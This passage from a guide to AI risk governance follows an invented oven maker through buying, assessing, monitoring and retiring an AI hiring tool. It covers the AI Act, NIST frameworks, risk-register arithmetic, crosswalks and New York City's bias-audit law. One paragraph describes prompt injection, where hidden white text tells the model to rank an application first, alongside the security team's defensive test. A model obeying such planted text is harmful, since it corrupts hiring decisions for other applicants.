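| Incident criteria | That they covered harm without an intrusion, and that somebody approved them before the incident |
| Timeline | When each person learned each fact, so that the auditor can recalculate every deadline |
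| Reporting decisions | Which laws the bank considered, who decided and why, including any decision not to report |
| Notifications | Copies with the time sent, and proof that the authority, the Ghent company and the applicants received them |
| Preserved evidence | The altered settings, model version, scores and logs, copied before the repair, with a list of everyone who handled them |
| Investigation log | Each action the responders took, in a form that nobody could quietly change later |
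| Affected people | How the bank identified the 300 women, and the result when it reconsidered their applications |
| Cause and correction | Why one stolen account could change the settings, what the bank changed, and a test of the new arrangement |

Some of these records are compulsory. The GDPR, for example, requires an organisation to document every personal data breach, even one it doesn't have to report. SP 800-61 notes that investigation records can contain sensitive information, so the bank should restrict who can read them.

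To look for missed AI incidents, an auditor can take 20 complaints from rejected applicants and ask who compared them with the incident criteria. This is a better test than reading the incident log, which lists only what somebody recognised as an incident.

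## One hiring tool taken through all the frameworks

A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, so an employer can't rely on complaints to reveal the software's mistakes. Hiring software also raises security, fairness and legal questions, so an employer that uses it may have to deal with most of the major frameworks. The following case and its figures are invented.

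A commercial oven maker with 2,000 employees has its headquarters in New York City, a factory in Rotterdam and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In January 2027 it buys a tool that ranks the applicants for each job. Recruiters phone the people near the top and reject the rest, usually without reading their applications. The tool's vendor, a Dublin firm with 60 employees, sends every application to a language model that a third company runs.

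Under the AI Act the hiring tool is a high-risk system, with the vendor as provider and the oven company as deployer. Their duties begin in December 2027. The Act exempts many older systems until their design changes significantly, but the vendor releases a new version every few months, so the oven company plans to comply from the start.

### From purchase to retirement

| Step | Owner | Record |
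|---|---|---|
| Inventory | IT asset manager | Entry with the vendor, the model maker, the model version, the approved purpose and the offices that use the tool |
| Risk tier | Compliance manager | One page: top tier, with reasons |
| Vendor review | Head of procurement | The vendor's answers, the scope of its certificates and the contract |
| Impact assessment | HR director | Results of a trial on old applications, the people affected and the planned measures |
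| Security controls | Chief information security officer | Access list, test results and an updated risk treatment plan |
| Approval | Chief operating officer | Signed decision with conditions and the name of the person who can suspend the tool |
| Monitoring | Head of recruitment | Monthly selection rates for each group, and a log of overruled rankings |
| Change control | IT change manager | Ticket for each new version, with the repeated trial attached |
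| Retirement | IT asset manager | Exported logs, and proof that the vendor and the model maker have deleted their copies |

The security team would normally list the tool as "recruitment software, personal data, Dublin". The asset manager learns of the model maker only by asking the vendor who else receives the applications.

The company's old rule sets the **risk tier** by how sensitive the data is. That would put the tool in the middle tier, because applications contain no card numbers or trade secrets. The compliance manager adds a second rating for harm to people outside the company and uses the higher of the two. The tool goes in the top tier because its ranking of applicants largely decides who gets called about a job.

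In the **vendor review**, procurement asks whether anyone trains models on the applications, how long each company keeps them and how much notice the customer gets of a new model. The oven company wants 30 days' notice, but the model maker gives the vendor only 14, so the contract specifies 10 days. The vendor won't show its test data, but it agrees to let the company export every score, which the company needs to monitor the tool.

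For the **impact assessment**, the HR director has the tool rank last year's 4,000 applications before any recruiter uses it. Half came from men and half from women. The tool ranks 30% of the men high enough for a phone interview, but only 21% of the women.

Most of the **security controls** already exist. The tool uses the company's normal login system, and recruiters see only the jobs they are filling. The new risk is that strangers write the text the model reads. An applicant can add white text on a white page telling the model to rank their application first, an attack called prompt injection. The security team adds such text to 50 old applications and checks whether those applications rise in the ranking.

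The chief operating officer gives the **approval** because HR has the most to gain from the tool. One condition is that HR first narrows the gap between men and women. Another is that recruiters read a random 5% of the low-ranked applications to find good applicants the tool has ranked too low.

**Monitoring** depends on what the company knows about its applicants. It can compare men and women in both offices, but it can compare ethnic groups only in New York, where applicants may choose to state their ethnicity. **Change control** has to cover the vendor and the model maker, which make nearly all the changes. After receiving notice of a new model, the company has ten days to re-rank the 4,000 old applications and compare the results.

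At **retirement**, the asset manager exports the logs before the vendor deletes anything. US federal rules require employers to keep job applications for a year, and longer if someone has filed a discrimination charge. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. The inventory entry stays, marked "retired", so that somebody can still answer questions about decisions the tool influenced.

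### Two entries in the risk register

| | Leak of applicant data | Unequal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An intruder copies the stored applications | The tool passes over women more often than men |
| Owner | Chief information security officer | HR director |
| Likelihood | 4% a year | It happened in the trial and will continue unless somebody corrects it |
| Cost to the company | $900,000 | $400,000 if applicants sue, with a 3% chance each year |
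| Expected yearly loss | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Effect on applicants | Strangers get 20,000 people's addresses and work histories | 30% of men and 21% of women get an interview |
| Limit | $15,000 a year | No selection ratio below 0.85 |
| Treatment | Delete old applications; add a second login step | Stop counting gaps in employment against applicants |
| After treatment | $9,000 a year | 27% and 24%, a ratio of 0.89 |

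The first entry uses an ordinary security calculation. The company estimates that a leak would cost $300,000 for investigators and lawyers plus $30 for each of 20,000 stored applications, or $900,000 in total.

0.04 × $900,000 = $36,000 a year

Deleting job applications that the company no longer has a reason to keep leaves 5,000 and cuts the cost of a leak to $450,000. The extra login step halves the probability of a leak from 4% to 2%, so the expected loss falls to $9,000 a year. The two controls are worth buying if together they cost less than $27,000 a year. The 4% is a guess, but the company would still want to delete the old applications if the true figure were 3% or 6%.

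The second entry starts with a ratio:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

US employers usually compare such a ratio with 0.80, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, describes it as a rule of thumb, not a law. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

The number of applicants matters too. If the tool had picked 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 2,000 of each, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The vendor finds that the model lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment, and more of the women have one because of parental leave. Removing that factor raises the ratio to 0.89.

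The company's lawyers put the chance of a lawsuit at 3% a year and its cost at $400,000, which gives an expected loss of $12,000 a year. By this measure, the leak is three times as important. But the $12,000 covers only what the company might pay, not the interviews the women lose every year whether or not anyone sues.

The expected loss can fall without the tool becoming any fairer. If the company hid its use of the tool, fewer applicants would suspect anything. If that cut the chance of a lawsuit to 1%, the expected loss would drop to $4,000, but the tool would still pass over the same women.

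It is better to count the applicants' losses as well as the company's, but a simple total still misses the harm, which lies in how the tool distributes interviews. The company holds 1,020 phone interviews whether or not the rates are equal. With equal rates, women would have had 510 of them instead of 420, so 90 interviews went to men. If every interview is worth the same, the men's gains cancel the women's losses and the total is zero.

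The law also limits decisions based on cost. A company may decide that a $30,000 control isn't worth buying to prevent a $12,000 loss, but not if it needs the control to stop unlawful discrimination. The register therefore needs the ratio and a limit for it, as well as the $12,000 figure, which is still useful for budgeting and insurance.

### From the risk register to the board

The company's directors won't read the security team's register or the HR department's. Witte's October draft, SP 800-221 revision 1, covers how risks from such registers reach an organisation's leaders. The draft revises the 2023 edition, which Witte co-wrote, and NIST accepted comments until 7 December 2026.

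In both editions, the organisation first *normalises* the risks by putting them on a common scale, then *aggregates* them by combining related entries from different departments. This produces an enterprise risk register. Leaders then select and rank the most important entries to make the enterprise risk profile.

The leak is easy to include in this process because it is already measured in dollars. The company combines it with 11 other risks of losing personal data into one enterprise entry, with an expected loss of $310,000 a year. This total is correct as an annual average, but it can hide how bad a single year could be. If one stolen administrator account opened all 12 systems, the company would suffer all 12 losses together. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to consider such combinations and, where necessary, give them their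 own entry.

Selection ratios are harder to combine. If the ratio is 0.70 in New York and 1.00 in Rotterdam, the average is 0.85, which is exactly the company's limit and hides the problem in New York. The HR director should report the lowest ratio and the number of people behind it.

The unequal selection could also be left out at the last stage, because a risk profile contains only the most significant risks. An entry worth $12,000 would not make the list at a company of this size. NIST's guidance offers two ways to avoid this.

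One option is to classify risks by the kind of objective they threaten. NIST notes that risk profiles often cover strategic, operational, reporting and compliance objectives. The leak mainly affects operations. Unequal selection belongs under compliance, where the organisation weighs it against other possible breaches of the law instead of against fires and late deliveries.

The other way is to set a limit that doesn't depend on money. NIST distinguishes *risk appetite*, a broad statement by senior leaders, from *risk tolerance*, a narrower, measurable one. In its example, the appetite is that email should work for most of the day, and the tolerance is no more than five minutes' interruption during core hours. The oven company's directors could declare that they won't accept unfair hiring to save recruiters' time, and set the tolerance at a minimum selection ratio of 0.85. A ratio of 0.70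 would then go to the directors, whatever a lawsuit would cost, because it is below that minimum.

This fits the draft revision reasonably well, since NIST says it recognises more than one way to quantify risk, within a discipline and across several. But the revision is still meant to express risks in terms of money, mission and reputation, so the company itself has to add the column for effects on applicants. Without that column, the directors might see "compliance: red" and ask only about the fine.

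After the correction, the ratio is 0.89, which is within the limit. The entry comes off the enterprise risk profile but stays in the HR register, because the next model could bring the gap back.

### Which document serves which framework

The company's security manager wants to avoid writing the same thing four times. A dash in the table means the framework has no close match. The ISO/IEC 42001 column lists the clauses and controls that would matter if the company or the vendor sought that certificate.

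| Document | AI RMF | CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | GOVERN 1.6 | ID.AM-02 | A.4.2 | – | Company |
| Risk register | MANAGE 1.3 | ID.RA-06, for the leak | 8.2, 8.3 | Article 9, for the vendor | Each keeps its own |
| Impact assessment | MAP 5.1 | – | 8.4 | – | Company |
| Supplier review and contract | MANAGE 3.1 | GV.SC-07 | A.10.3 | Article 25, between vendor and model maker | Company; the vendor has its own contract with the model maker |
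| Instructions for use | MAP 2.2 | – | A.9.4 | Articles 13 and 26 | Vendor writes them; both keep them |
| Technical documentation | MEASURE 2.1 | – | A.6.2.7 | Article 11 | Vendor |
| Selection-rate reports | MEASURE 2.11 | – | A.6.2.6 | Article 9 for the vendor's tests, 26 for the company's monitoring | Each keeps its own |
| Access list and reviews | MEASURE 2.7 | PR.AA-05 | –, but ISO/IEC 27001 covers it | Article 15, for the vendor | Each keeps its own |
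| Event logs | MEASURE 2.4 | PR.PS-04 | A.6.2.8 | Articles 12 and 26 | Whoever controls them, here mostly the vendor |
| Approval, with the overseer's name | MANAGE 1.1 | GV.RR-02 | A.9.2 | Article 26 | Company |
| Notice to applicants, with a way to appeal | MEASURE 3.3 | – | A.8.5 | Article 26 | Company |
| Incident plan | MANAGE 4.3 | ID.IM-04 | A.8.4 | Articles 26 and 73 | Each keeps its own |

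CSF 2.0 has no close match for five of the twelve documents: the impact assessment, the instructions, the technical documentation, the selection rates and the notice to applicants. A company that had only extended its security programme would probably lack them.

The impact assessment is the easiest one to get wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it, and so in effect does the AI RMF for anyone who adopts MAP 5.1. A private oven maker doesn't have to do the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment for a hiring tool, even though it sounds like the same thing. EU data protection law probably does require an assessment of the tool's use of personal data, so the HR director can write one document with a part for the AI impact assessment and a part for data protection.

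The last column matters most when the companies are in a dispute. The Act gives authorities access to the technical documentation but gives customers no such general right, so the oven company needs a contract clause entitling it to the test results. It should also export the logs every month, because a vendor with 60 employees could go bankrupt and the only record of the scores could be lost.

### How official crosswalks are made

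People who build such tables usually start from crosswalks. NIST publishes official ones through its National Online Informative References programme (OLIR). An expert on a document, who may work for NIST, another standards body or a company, fills in a template that pairs the document's items with those of a NIST document. NIST checks the template, invites public comments for 30 days and adds the result to an online catalogue.

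In the more careful mappings, the expert also states whether two items are equal, one contains the other, or they merely overlap, and whether this judgement rests on the wording, the meaning or the practical result. NIST's February 2024 guide to mapping also allows a plain crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 is of this kind.

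Requirements that share a row in a crosswalk aren't necessarily equal. Any sensible crosswalk would match the event-log requirements in PR.PS-04, control A.6.2.8 and Article 26. But if the oven company deletes its logs after 90 days, it could satisfy CSF 2.0 and ISO/IEC 42001, because neither sets a retention period, and still break the AI Act's six-month minimum. The logs may also need different contents. A list of logins is good evidence for PR.PS-04 but wouldn't help an applicant find out why she ranked 340th.

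Chaining matches between frameworks is also risky. ID.RA-06 in CSF 2.0 overlaps with MANAGE 1.3 in the AI RMF because both involve planning a response to a risk, and MANAGE 1.3 overlaps with Article 9 because both cover harm to people. But ID.RA-06 is about cybersecurity, so a register that fully satisfies it may contain nothing about women's chances of getting an interview.

Crosswalks also go out of date. When NIST revised its guidance on enterprise risk in December 2025, the official mapping for that guidance still referred to version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, 22 months after NIST released version 2.0.

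A crosswalk is still a good way to find evidence that might meet two requirements. Before reusing the evidence, the security manager should read both requirements and write the stricter one in the row, such as "six months" for the logs. An auditor can check this quickly by choosing three rows and asking which differences the company found. If the company found none in any of the three, somebody probably copied the table.

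### New York City's bias audits

Nobody outside the company checked the HR director's test of the tool, and an employer with a bad result could keep it secret. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to prevent that. Under the law, as summarised in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

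An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The employer posts a summary on its website. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the oven company could publish a ratio of 0.70, change nothing and still comply. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since 1 January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice. In Illinois, by contrast, the company could break the law by using a discriminatory tool even if it published the results.

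Publishing a low ratio is also risky, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit under federal discrimination law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue. An employer may therefore prefer to conclude that the city's law doesn't apply to it, and the law's definition of a covered tool makes this fairly easy. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The oven company is covered because its recruiters reject low-ranked people without reading their applications. If a competitor with the same tool had recruiters glance at every application and described the score as one factor among several, it could conclude that it needs no audit.

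### The study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* tested what a job seeker could find out. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
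|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", and they don't conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

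The study has some limits. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only four months. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers send to applicants later. But the main problem is that even a perfect search couldn't have separated the lawful employers from the others.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, which looks suspiciously good. Hiring tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.80. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish it. Before the students began, one employer in the city had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of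 the data, which removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor, or whoever sets standards for auditors, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult when the employer pays for the audit but a vendor runs the model, as with the oven company's tool.

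### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The misrouting matters because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

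The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and method, and publication. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison covers only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that published nothing.

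The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because it had missed most of the problems in the reports it did read. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and yearly checks that audits are up to date. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department, citing a lack of resources, declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

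An employer that decides its tool isn't covered therefore still runs little risk of being caught. For an honest employer, the law is most useful as a reason to have its figures independently checked, but only if the figures are its own. *Null Compliance* found reports from 18 employers, but only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. The rules allow employers to pool their data, and a first-time user may rely on other employers' results because it has none of its own. The oven company's vendor offers such a report, based on 40 customers, with a ratio of 0.91 for women, and the company could lawfully have published it on the day its own trial produced 0.70.
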